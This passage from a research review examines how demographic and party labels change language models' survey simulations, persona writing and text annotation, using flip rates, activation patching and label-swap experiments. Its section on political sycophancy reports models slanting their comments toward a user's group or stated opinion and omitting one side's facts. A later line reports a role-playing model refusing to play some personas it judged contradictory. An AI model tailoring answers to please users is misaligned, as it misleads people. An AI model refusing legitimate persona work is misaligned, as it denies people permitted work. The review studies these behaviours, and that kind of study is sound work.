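| Mistral-7B | 0.1% / 2.4% | 0.7% / 0% | 0.1% / 2.8% | 0.6% / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.3% | 0.6% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.4% / 3.0% | 2.3% / 7.5% | 0.7% / 0% | 2.0% / 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.0% / 7.7% | 7.7% / 12.7% | 1.5% / 0% | 2.2% / 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3% / 8.3% | 6.0% / 5.0% | 12.2% / 2.8% | 12.8% / 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5.9% / 7.1% | 13.0% / 17.5% | 9.7% / 2.8% | 22.9% / 25.0% |
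| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% / 8.3% | 8.0% / 6.3% | 10.5% / 13.9% | 32.5% / 33.3% |

When the education label changed, Llama-3-8B flipped its answers on about a third of claims in both tests. If it used the label only where it was informative, it would have flipped less often on the balanced claims. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the flips, because the model flipped only 1.8% of its answers when the gender label changed. DeepSeek-7B showed the same pattern at a lower rate.

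The balanced test is small, however. The paper's examples include 36 cases for education, and every education rate on the balanced claims is a multiple of 1/36. Llama-3-8B's 33.3% therefore appears to be 12 flips, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 50%. A match between two small groups also doesn't prove that the populations agree. If four people in each group judged a claim and one in each believed it, the groups would match exactly, but the shares of believers in the two populations could still be very different. The problem is probably worst for education, because few participants had not finished high school; one of the paper's comparisons by education includes only six.

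Some models also explained their predictions, and Borah and colleagues treat explanations that cite the label as further evidence of stereotyping. Mistral-7B's explanations on gender were that a man would probably believe headlines on international politics and economic deals, and that a woman would probably be informed about global news and economics. All 36 of its explanations for the balanced education cases mentioned education. One, for a person who had not finished school, was that such people are less likely to have the knowledge to judge the claim. Yet swapping the education label changed none of the model's predictions on those cases, so an explanation that cites a label isn't good evidence that the label changed the answer.

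### When some belief statements are missing

In a third test, Borah and colleagues removed 70% of the belief statements they had given the models, to see whether a demographic label could make up for the missing ones. They compared predictions from the remaining beliefs with predictions from the same beliefs plus the label. The flip rate here therefore measures the effect of adding a label, not of swapping one. It ranged from 0.35% for Mistral-7B to 12.3% for Qwen3-4B, both with rural or urban residence as the label.

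Adding the label did not reliably make predictions more accurate. It raised accuracy for Qwen on all four attributes, and for Mistral and xAI's Grok-4-Fast on most of them. For the other models, the label had mixed or harmful effects, especially with education and residence. When no beliefs were missing, adding the label raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

Most of the belief statements came from the person's demographic group rather than from the person. Borah and colleagues used the group's most common answers to 126 questions from the World Values Survey. A persona described as urban, for example, received the typical answers of urban Americans. Those answers already reflect the group, so naming it adds little even if group membership matters a great deal. The small gains therefore don't show that models need labels less once they know what a person thinks. Testing whether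 stated content can replace a label would require answers that the person actually gave.

### Training a model to ignore the swap

Borah and colleagues also tried to reduce flips by training in two stages. In the first, they froze the language model and trained a small add-on to predict how each demographic group answers questions from the World Values Survey. In the second, they froze the add-on as well, combined its output with the language model's representation of a claim, and trained a classifier to predict whether a person would believe the claim. They used six groups, defined by gender, age and education, because the larger set of judgments did not record where people lived.

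Flip rates fell to nearly zero. On a mix of the two original datasets, the trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B never flipped, and Qwen2.5-14B flipped on 0.8% of cases. None of the three flipped on a second set of participants. Training more of the model's parameters worked less well, and Qwen then flipped on 11% of cases in the second set. Accuracy also improved. Llama-3-8B was right 88.4% of the time on the second set after the two-stage training, compared with 68.0% after ordinary one-stage training.

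Even with a flip rate of zero, changing or removing the label moved the predicted probability by 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model and dataset. These changes could be too small for some claims and too large for others, so a flip rate of zero doesn't mean that the model has learned the correct effect of each label.

The high accuracy may also have a simpler explanation. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of participants judged headlines from the same pool used in training. A classifier that learned only how most people judge each headline would never change its prediction when a profile field was swapped, yet it could still be right most of the time because people agree about many of the headlines. To show that it simulates different people, a classifier would have to be more accurate than this majority rule on headlines that people disagree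 about.

Borah and colleagues warn that a flip alone does not prove stereotyping, since it may reflect a real difference between groups. The balanced claims were meant to rule out such differences, so the education flips of Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on those claims are the study's best evidence that a label changed predictions without good reason. This evidence comes from two small models and a few dozen cases.

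### Replacing a whole identity

Robbani tested whether the models' answers change enough. He used Pew survey data in the OpinionQA format and defined 169 groups by two attributes each, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. The groups were of six types, including age with party and education with income. He gave Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, a group's description and a question, and read its answer from the probabilities of the option letters.

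To measure the effect of replacing group *A* with group *B* in the prompt, he calculated how much closer this brought the model's answers to group *B*'s real answers:

$$W(\hat{p}_A,\,p_B) - W(\hat{p}_B,\,p_B)$$

Here *p̂<sub>A</sub>* and *p̂<sub>B</sub>* are the model's distributions for the two groups, *p<sub>B</sub>* is the real distribution for group *B*, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance. The average gain from replacing the identity was about 0.004 steps on the answer scale, less than 2% of the model's average error of about 0.37 steps. In two of the three types he checked, the model's answers for a group were no more likely to be closer to that group's real answers than to another group's.

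The calculation measures how much the new label helped, which can be less than how far the answers moved. If the label moves some answers toward the truth and others away from it, the gains and losses cancel. The percentage also looks small because the gain is divided by the model's error, which is large. Suppose two real groups differ by 0.1 steps and the model reproduces that difference perfectly, but its answers for both groups are 0.37 steps off. Swapping one group's label for the other's could then reduce the error by at most 0.1 steps, or 27%, even though the swap moved the answers by the right amount.

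The effect of a swap is easier to interpret when compared with the real difference between groups. In one example from Robbani, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points. Replacing the persona moved the model's answer by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real difference. That is much more than 2%, but far too little. We can't tell from one question how large the shortfall is in general.

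Robbani repeated the test on the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, and the swap moved predictions by 3.9% of their error. The original model's figure on the same questions was 3.2%. The under-2% result is not comparable because it came from the first set of questions. The instruction-tuned model also made larger errors, averaging 0.66 steps instead of 0.37, so its answers moved about twice as far in absolute terms. They also moved in the right direction more reliably. For 64% of pairs, the model's answer for a group was closer to that group's real answer than to the other group's.

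The effect depended heavily on the attributes. The swap moved the original model's predictions by 9.2% of their error for combinations of race and political ideology, but by only 1.0% for education and income.

### What the activations contain

A model could ignore a label because it has learned nothing useful about the group, or because what it has learned doesn't affect its answers. To separate these possibilities, Robbani examined Mistral-7B's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. He built two tables of distances between groups. One recorded how much each pair of groups differed in their real survey answers, averaged over up to 300 questions. The other recorded how much the model's activations differed when the prompt described one group instead of the other.

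The method is like comparing two mileage charts, one in miles and the other in kilometres. The charts describe a similar map if cities that are far apart on one are also far apart on the other. Robbani measured the similarity by the rank correlation between the two tables, which would be 1 if they put all pairs of groups in the same order.

Robbani made this comparison at 1,089 places in the model, most of them attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. One head in the eleventh layer had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.67 with the survey distances, depending on the type of group. Testing so many places is bound to produce some good matches by chance, so he also shuffled the group labels repeatedly and recorded the best match among all the heads each time. For every type of group, the best real match was better than chance would explain.

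Some of the similarity could come from the words alone. The phrase "some college" resembles "college graduate", and people with those levels of education may also have similar opinions. After Robbani controlled for the similarity of the words, that head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion, it fell to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. For the other four types, it remained between 0.37 and 0.59.

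To test whether such information affects the answers, he used activation patching. He first ran the model on a prompt describing one group and saved the activations at the words that named the group. He then ran a prompt describing another group and replaced its activations at the same point with the saved ones. If the group affects the answer through those activations, the model should now answer the second prompt more as it answered the first.

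Replacing the outputs of all 32 heads in the eleventh layer had a clear effect for only one type of group, race with political ideology, where it produced 42% of the change that came from replacing the identity in the prompt. The effect for age and party was similar in size (41%) but not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For education and income, where the activations matched the survey especially well, no layer had a clear effect. Replacing the output of only the head with the good map never reliably moved answers in the right direction, and for race and religion it moved them in the wrong direction.

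These results suggest that a model can contain information about groups without it having much effect on the model's answers, but the evidence is limited. Robbani patched only 12 pairs of groups for each type, and only one layer at a time in nearly all the tests. If several layers carry the same information, replacing it in one may do little because the others still supply the original. The comparison of distances also used prompts without a survey question. When Robbani added questions, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10, and it fell for four of the other five types too.

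Robbani trained a simple linear model to predict a group's answers from the activations of the one head. Its predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the survey than Mistral-7B's own answers, but they barely captured which groups were more likely to give a particular answer to each question. A forecast that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate than the linear model. The head's representation of the groups is reasonably good on average over hundreds of questions, but it may be too coarse to support a correct swap effect on any one of them, even if the model made full use of it.

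### Why the effects differ so much

The choice of model accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Borah and colleagues gave seven models the same claims and education labels, yet the flip rates ranged from 0.6% to 32.5%. Mistral-7B was the least sensitive. Robbani tested the same instruction-tuned version on different questions, and it reacted weakly to labels there too. Robbani's result may therefore reflect Mistral-7B more than language models in general.

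Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3-8B is about as large as Mistral-7B but flipped far more often. The developer doesn't explain it either, since Mistral Large 3, a much newer and larger model from the same company, had the second-largest role shift in the Lithuanian study, at 0.78 SD. Mistral-7B wasn't given the Lithuanian questionnaire in these experiments, though, so the contrast between the two Mistral models could also come from the task.

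The size of the effect also depends on the attribute, mainly on how relevant it is to the question. Managerial role is an obvious cue in a questionnaire about work, and gender is a much weaker one. Changing education strongly affected Llama-3-8B's judgments of whether someone would believe a doubtful claim, where schooling may seem relevant. Changing education or income hardly affected Mistral-7B's answers to Pew's much broader range of questions. Robbani also averaged over many pairs of groups, some of which share an attribute or hold similar opinions. The correct effect for such pairs is small, which lowers the average even for a perfect model.

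Reading answers from letter probabilities may hide effects that would appear in a written reply. For instance, a model with a strong preference for option A may choose it for every group. Robbani therefore limits his conclusion about the identity swap to this method. The method can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B also flipped its answers very rarely when Borah and colleagues had it write them. However, flip rates can also miss such effects.

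The Lithuanian study used a measure that makes consistent changes look large. It averaged several questions into each scale and divided the shift by the SD of the scale scores. Averaging cancels some of the variation between people, so a scale score has a smaller SD than a single answer. If a scale has *k* questions with equal SDs and a correlation of *r* between each pair, then

$$\frac{s_{\text{scale}}}{s_{\text{question}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

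When a scale averages six questions with correlations of 0.4, its SD is 0.71 times that of a single question. If a label moves every answer by 0.35 SD of a single question, the same shift is 0.49 SD of the scale, because the scale's SD is a smaller unit.

Answering all 68 questions in one reply could also strengthen a label's effect, because the model's early answers become part of the text it uses to produce later ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not repeat the swaps with the questionnaire split up, but they did test the format by itself. When Llama 4 Maverick answered each scale in a separate call, the average paired effect on its scores was 1.26, more than twice its *d<sub>z</sub>* of 0.59 for the role swap. Splitting the questionnaire therefore changed this model's answers more consistently than turning managers into non-managers did. The format test used only 30 employees, but the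 difference is large enough to matter.

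## When the label and the stated opinion disagree

In most of the profile swaps above, the prompt included little or nothing the person had said, so the label had little or no stated opinion to override. In a harder test, the prompt describes someone whose label and opinion conflict, such as a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Researchers have run such tests on models that answer a user and on models that play a persona.

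### A user's group and a user's opinion

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to side with the people they are talking to. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 450 dilemmas about US policy on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, then turn each one into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-paid workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas.

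Thirteen models commented on every item in four conditions:

| | No opinion | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity** | The news item alone (the baseline) | The item and a first-person argument for the left or right, with no clues about the writer |
| **Identity** | The item and a description of the user's political group | The item, the description, and an argument for the left or right in that group's voice |

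The groups were the nine in Pew's 2021 political typology, from Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. GPT-4.1 wrote both a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument for every group and item, so some users agreed with their group and others didn't. Each model wrote 13,500 comments in total.

A panel of three language models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The panel received the dilemma, the news item and the comment, but not the user's argument. Fu and colleagues averaged the three scores and subtracted the baseline score to get the shift.

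All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between the groups that moved a model's comments furthest right and furthest left was 15.8 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 points for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the user did express an opinion, replacing a left-leaning argument with a right-leaning one moved Llama's comments 10.3 points to the right but moved Kimi's 5.2 points to the left. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to opinion had a rank correlation of −0.76, so a model that shifts little in response to one may shift a lot in response to the other.

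With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. The measure also ranks Kimi as least susceptible to opinions because it shifted in the wrong direction, although it shifted much further than Qwen3-32B, which shifted by only 1.1 points.

The two kinds of information also appeared in different places, the group description in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the opinion in the user's message. Fu and colleagues tried the opposite placement on 30 items, testing identity on Qwen3-32B and opinion on Llama. Both effects remained significant, so placement can't explain them entirely. But each effect was tested on only one model, which can't show whether all 13 models would keep their ranking.

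The identity cue also gave the model much more information than a label would. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives includes their support for Donald Trump and the share of them who favour military strength over diplomacy (75%). On a dilemma about military spending, a model could read the group's opinion directly from the prompt. A single word such as "conservative" might have had a smaller effect.

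### Which one the models followed

When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The average shifts from the identity alone and the opinion alone add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. Some of this gap arises because the averages ignore direction. If the identity alone moves a comment 4 points right and the opinion alone moves it 4 points left, the sizes of the two shifts add up to 8 points, but the combined shift would be zero even if the effects were perfectly additive.

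Only cases where the identity and opinion agree can test whether the effects add up. In those cases, the average shift was 5.4 to 6.4 points. This also fell short of the sum, though the ends of the scale limit how far a comment can move. When the identity and opinion conflicted, the average shift was 3.9 to 5.0 points. Models may often have followed one signal instead of producing a comment between the two, but this average can't show which signal they followed, because a 4.5-point shift toward the group counts the same as one toward the opinion.

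Fu and colleagues found that almost every model leaned toward the side the user had argued for. The clearest exceptions involved Committed Conservatives who made a left-leaning argument. For these users, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8.

Even without a group description, Kimi moved right when a user argued for the left, so some of the 6.9 points may come from a tendency to move away from the user's position.

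The arguments may also be at fault, because GPT-4.1 did not always argue for the side it was assigned. In a supposedly right-leaning argument about parental leave, a member of the Outsider Left describes a cousin who arranged flexible hours with her boss, then calls for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". A model that replied by supporting paid leave would be following the text. If some of the left-leaning arguments by Committed Conservatives had the same problem, a shift to the right would not mean that the model had ignored them. Annotators checked a sample of 30 arguments written in a group's voice and judged that 78.3% clearly fitted the group, but Fu and colleagues don't report whether those arguments took the intended side. Having the panel score the arguments as well as the comments would show how often the arguments took the wrong side.

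The exact size of the shifts is uncertain too. Pairs of judges ranked the models' baseline leanings almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91, but their correlations for the combined shifts were only 0.38 to 0.76. On 100 comments from the combined condition, the panel's scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the three judges, so it helped score its own comments.

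Users may find it harder to notice a shift toward their group than a shift toward their opinion. The panel flagged 9% of baseline comments for leaving out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 20% when the prompt gave only the group, 28% when it gave only an opinion and 39% when it gave both.

An assistant commenting on the news has no obvious reason to adopt either the user's opinion or her group's, and disagreeing with her may even be useful to her. A simulated respondent, however, has to keep the opinion in her profile, so contradicting it would be an error in a survey. The experiment gives some evidence that group information can outweigh a stated opinion, but it doesn't show how often a simulated respondent would contradict her profile.

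### When the model also plays a persona

Fu and colleagues repeated the four conditions with five models that had a political persona of their own. The persona largely determined a model's starting stance. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the persona explained 24.9% of the variance in stance, the user's group 6.4%, and the user's opinion 5.7%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the user's group explained more than the persona did (14.5% versus 11.2%). But in all five models, the persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in the size of the shifts, so playing a committed partisan did little to stop the user from swaying a model.

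These runs come closer to a simulated survey, but the opinion still belongs to the user, so no persona has to reconcile its label with its own opinion. The results do suggest that a simulated respondent's answers could depend on who seems to be asking the questions. Wali and Tayyab also found that both the party label and a persona's other traits affected how far its views moved in simulated deliberation.

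Fu and colleagues found that adding a second signal about the user usually made little difference, but this may not apply when the label and opinion belong to the persona. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican who believed the government should provide fewer services, then had it rate statements about other subjects, including abortion and marijuana, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Its average agreement with six liberal statements fell from 2.43 to −0.54. The party label alone and the belief alone also lowered agreement, but much less.

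### Personas who disagree with their group

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave each persona both a demographic label and an opinion. They took both from the Pew data in OpinionQA and used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, and men and women. For each pair, they chose 20 opinions on which the two groups differed strongly. They left out opinions held by more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents, and any held by fewer than 5% of a group, to avoid personas that match very few real people.

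A persona was incongruous if its opinion was less common in its own group than in the other group. This definition is fairly loose, since an opinion can be less common among men than among women and still be common among men.

For each persona, seven models wrote statements that the persona would agree with but others would not. GPT-4 then decided whether each of the 105,000 statements supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one. The table gives the percentage that supported the persona's opinion, averaged over the models.

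| Topic | No group label | Label that fits the opinion | Label that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The last two columns cover the same opinions with the label swapped. Because the prompt states the opinion outright, the swap should not change the persona's position. The actual effect averaged 9.7 percentage points over the three topics and was nearly 17 points on politics. The first column shows that the conflicting label caused the effect, since a matching label hardly helped.

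GPT-3.5 is the clearest example. On politics, it supported the requested opinion in every statement when the prompt had no group label. When the label conflicted with the opinion, it did so in only 83.5% of statements and argued for the wrong side in the rest. A conflicting label made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 on race and gender, but the smallest model had trouble with all three topics. Across all the models, the gap between prompts with no label and prompts with a conflicting label tended to be larger for opinions that divided the groups more.

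Liu and colleagues suggest that the models generalise too readily from the demographic label. The instructions could also explain part of the gap, because asking for statements that others would reject may lead a model to write about what most distinguishes the group.

Scoring a dissenter's statement is also difficult. One statement in the study supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for a path to citizenship, whereas human annotators thought its writer more likely favoured stricter enforcement. A conservative who supports citizenship might well argue this way. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on most statements, but a strict judge could mistake a realistic conservative argument for a failure to follow the prompt.

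Many people disagree with their group on something. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. If those beliefs were equally common and independent of one another, about 6% of people would hold any given one. A model that gave everyone their own side's answer would be right about 94% of the time on each question, but it would misrepresent nearly half of the people on at least one.

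The seven models are long out of date, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) had three frontier models write as Nepalis with different views on emigration. They found no difference between personas that fit Western assumptions and those with Nepali collectivist values. But the study varied how well personas fit Western norms, not whether a persona's label matched its stated opinion, and it used only 108 texts.

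The models in that test conveyed individual parts of a persona, such as her motive or her mood, 59 to 77% of the time, but the whole persona only 33% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had trouble combining the parts, because if four parts each came through 68% of the time independently, all four would come through only 21% of the time. A model can therefore fail to convey a persona's unusual opinion just because it is unreliable, even if the opinion doesn't conflict with her label.

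*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, a role-playing model, refused to play some personas, treating them as contradictory. In a simulated survey, such refusals would remove some of the respondents whose opinions conflict with their demographic labels.

### Training a model to keep unusual opinions

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to fix the problem through training. They used Pew respondents' answers on seven subjects and described each person mainly by ideology and income. Their method, QuirkyMind, has three steps:

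1. It represents the persona both as ordinary text and as an embedding of that text. A small network turns the embedding into "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words.
2. It goes through a series of questions that the person answered. Training alternates between bringing the model's internal representation of the persona closer to her real answer and adjusting the soft tokens so that the model writes that answer.
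3. It trains a small set of additional weights to answer new questions or write free text as the persona.

The first half of step 2 uses a contrastive loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{s(r')}}$$

Here *r* is the person's real answer, the sum runs over all the answer options, and *s* measures how similar an option's embedding is to the model's representation of the persona. The loss is small only if the real answer is much more similar to that representation than the other options are. A conservative's liberal answer counts as much as a typical one, so the model can't reduce the loss on it by predicting the typical conservative answer.

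Accuracy improved but remained low. On incongruous cases, Mistral's accuracy rose from 26.8% with a plain prompt to 38.2%, and Qwen's rose from 27.8% to 36.5%. On congruous cases, Mistral reached 40.6% and Qwen 39.8%. Llama's results are hard to interpret because its reported overall accuracy (40.7%) is higher than its accuracy on both congruous (35.4%) and incongruous cases (33.9%), which is impossible if the overall figure is an average of the two.

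These gains probably don't come from overcoming stereotypes. A model that relied on the group's typical answers would do much better on congruous cases than on incongruous ones. But with the plain prompt, Mistral did badly on both, scoring 28.5% and 26.8% respectively. The definition of incongruity was also very broad. It covered anyone whose answer differed from the group's most common one, which made 61% of cases incongruous.

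The scores on politics suggest a simpler fault. With a plain prompt, Llama, Qwen and Mistral all scored exactly 13.8%, which is unlikely unless they gave the same answers regardless of the persona. Mistral's score rose to 47.2% after training, its largest gain on any subject, but it could have achieved this by switching to a more popular option for everyone. The trained models also received some of the person's earlier answers, which the plain prompt left out, so the extra information may explain part of the improvement.

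Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 remaining errors into four types. In the most common (36%), the persona faded as the conversation grew longer. In 12.5%, the model made a person with conflicting views consistent. For example, someone who was socially liberal and supported military spending would lose one of those views. Chu and colleagues suspect the way they trained the model contributes to this, because it rewards consistency.

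### What else a dissenter believes

The model has to keep the stated opinion and also predict the person's views on other issues. It can go wrong by treating a conservative who supports the bus tax as if she had never said so, or by treating her as a liberal on everything. By the Bayesian standard, the probability it gives each view should equal the share of real conservatives supporting the tax who hold that view.

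Suppose that 80% of a party's members oppose the tax and 80% hold the party's usual view on guns. If *r* is the correlation between these two positions among party members, then

$$P(\text{party view on guns} \mid \text{supports the tax}) = 0.8\,(1 - r)$$

If party members' views on the tax and on guns are uncorrelated, 80% of the party's tax supporters hold its view on guns, the same share as in the rest of the party. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 72%, so the party line is still a good guess. With a correlation of 0.4, it is 48%, so the party line is right only about half the time. A model that exaggerates the correlation will portray people who disagree with their party on one issue as supporters of the other party.

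Political scientists have long found that most people's opinions are only loosely connected. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* draws on Philip Converse's 1964 argument that it is mostly people who follow politics closely who have consistent ideologies. Supporting the bus tax may reveal almost nothing about someone's view on guns if she pays little attention to politics, but may signal a broader break with the party if she is a committed activist. Few persona prompts include how closely the person follows politics.

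Simulated people are much more consistent than real people. In the paper's tests on three US surveys, simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real answers. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest closed model tested, had the most extreme results, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more alike. These correlations are for the whole public, so they can't be used as *r* within a party, but they show that the models connect issues too strongly.

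Raising the temperature weakens the connections by making answers more random, but real people mostly give the same answer when asked again. Qwen personas given a higher temperature, longer backstories or an instruction to be diverse were only 33 to 59% as consistent over repeated questions as real people were over ten days. A persona like this might support the bus tax in one run and oppose it in the next, rather than consistently hold an unusual opinion.

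The paper addresses this by writing lasting disagreements with their own political side into the personas. Each persona is given a level of political engagement, a set of values and a position on each issue relative to most people who share her politics, such as "somewhat more liberal" on taxes. Personas who rarely follow politics get the most disagreements, and highly engaged ones get none. With this change, on the survey that included climate policy and veterans' care, correlations between Qwen's answers on unrelated issues were only 1.10 times as strong as in real people's answers, and its personas were 95% as consistent as real people. The pattern of correlations still differed more from the human pattern than the patterns in two human samples differ from each other.

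The method chooses these disagreements at random, without using anything respondents have said. It can give a simulated party a more realistic number of dissenters, but it can't identify which real members disagree or what they disagree about.

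## Identical comments attributed to different groups

When a model codes, rates or summarises a comment, the writer's group should matter only if the words are ambiguous. Several experiments test whether models meet this standard by showing them the same comment under different names.

### Austrian manifestos under four party names

The best evidence comes from an experiment that researchers ran first on people and later on models. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed the party names. They then gave each statement either no party or one of four, chosen at random: the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Ten coders decided whether each statement took a positive or negative view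 of immigration, or was neutral or unclear. Three of the five versions of one statement read, in English:

- We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy.
- We **Greens** stand for a modern and objective immigration policy.
- We **Freedomites** stand for a modern and objective immigration policy.

The Greens wrote the original statement, according to Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix. The coders rated statements attributed to the Greens more positively and those attributed to the Freedom Party more negatively. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

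Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded all five versions of every statement ten times at temperature 0, and the researchers kept the most common answer. The ten runs mostly agreed, so random variation can't explain much of the difference between versions. All four party labels affected the codings, which were more positive when statements were attributed to the Greens or Social Democrats and more negative when they were attributed to the People's Party or Freedom Party.

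### Why one label has two effect sizes

The 2024 paper gives two estimates of the Greens' effect on the models. One is an increase of about 46 percentage points in "positive" codings, compared with 22 points in people. The other is 13.9 points. *LLMs as annotators* (2025), the journal version, reports only the second estimate.

Both estimates come from a regression that places statements on a scale from negative to positive. A party label moves a statement along the scale by an amount *b*, and the statement counts as positive above a cut-off *c*:

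$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c - b}}$$

The larger estimate comes from a version of the regression that gives each statement its own starting position. For a statement of middling content, *c* is 1.78 and *b* for the Greens' label is 2.19, so the label raises the probability of "positive" from 14% to 60%. The smaller estimate ignores differences between statements. There *c* is 0.33 and *b* is 0.56, so the probability rises from 42% to 56%, which is roughly the change in the share of all codings that are positive. This increase is much smaller because many statements are so clearly positive or negative that no party name changes their coding.

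The 22 points for people also describe a middling statement, so they should be compared with 46, not 13.9. Even that comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the models are more consistent. If a statement lies just below the cut-off, a label with a small effect changes a perfectly consistent coder's answer every time. The same effect changes the answers of ten people who often disagree with one another only some of the time.

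Averaging over all the statements largely avoids this problem. The human study used a similar regression based on the normal distribution, whose average over statements is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - c}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where *σ*² is the variance between statements and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With the appendix's estimates (*b* = 0.63 for the Greens, *c* = 0.02 and *σ*² = 7.1), the share of positive codings rises from about 50% to 58%. The table compares such averages for all four parties. The human figures, and the models' figure for the People's Party, are rough calculations from the published coefficients.

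| Party named | Change in "positive" codings, people | Change in "positive" codings, models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +9 points | +14 points |
| Social Democrats | 0 | +7 points |
| People's Party | 0 | −2 points |
| Freedom Party | −6 points | −16 points |

On this measure, the models reacted about one and a half times as strongly as people to the Greens and two and a half times as strongly to the Freedom Party. The human averages have a margin of error of about 3 points, so people may have reacted to the People's Party as strongly as the models did. That margin is too small to explain the difference between the models' and people's reactions to the Social Democrats.

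The four models also differed in how party names affected their coding. Naming the Greens had a stronger effect on both Llama models than on people or the OpenAI models, and GPT-3.5 did not code statements as negative more often when they named the People's Party. When a statement named the Freedom Party, the OpenAI models were 25 to 27 points more likely than people to code it as negative. Part of that gap is not due to the label, because these models also coded more statements as negative than people did when no party was named.

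All four models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the Austrian experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Does the party name clarify a vague statement?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that using a party name isn't necessarily a mistake. Their example is "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help or a threat, depending on which party says it.

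A reader who gave the party name the same weight for every statement would still change her mind mostly about vague ones. If the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a positive meaning by nine, the probability that a statement is positive would rise from 50% without a label to 90% with it, but a statement that started at 95% would rise only to about 99%.

Some of the results fit this account. When a party was named, the models were most likely to change their coding of statements they had coded as neutral without a label. When the statement named the Social Democrats, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral codings to positive and none to negative. People changed similar shares in both directions, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than an inference from the party.

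The effect of the party name also depended on the topic. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues where the parties had no well-known positions. Some models' answers changed when a party was named, but which party it was made no consistent difference. The models therefore appear to use what their training text associates with the Freedom Party on immigration, rather than treating the party's name as negative on every subject.

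The OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a coding from positive to neutral when the statement named the Freedom Party. This change is harder to defend, because the model had coded the same words as positive when no party was named. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect, and the names of the Greens and Social Democrats then made the codings even more positive than before.

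Whether the defence works also depends on what the codings are for. A voter predicting what a party will do should use everything she knows about it, but a researcher coding manifestos to measure where the parties stand can't let the coder assume the answer. If the party name turns vague statements positive, the Greens will look favourable to immigration partly because the model already associated them with that view, and a party that had quietly changed its position would appear not to have moved. The coding instructions also allowed "unclear", which is the right answer for a vague statement if the coder is meant to judge what its words convey.

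Label swaps may exaggerate how often labels cause errors in practice, because most of the labels in a swap are false, while an accurate label often repeats what the words already suggest. In *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025), 508 Americans placed political statements on a scale from liberal to conservative. Half of them saw the speaker's party, which always matched the statement's politics. The label barely changed where people placed the statements or how much they agreed with them. The study didn't test mismatched labels, such as a liberal statement attributed to a Republican, but it suggests that a matching party label adds little to a statement whose politics are already clear.

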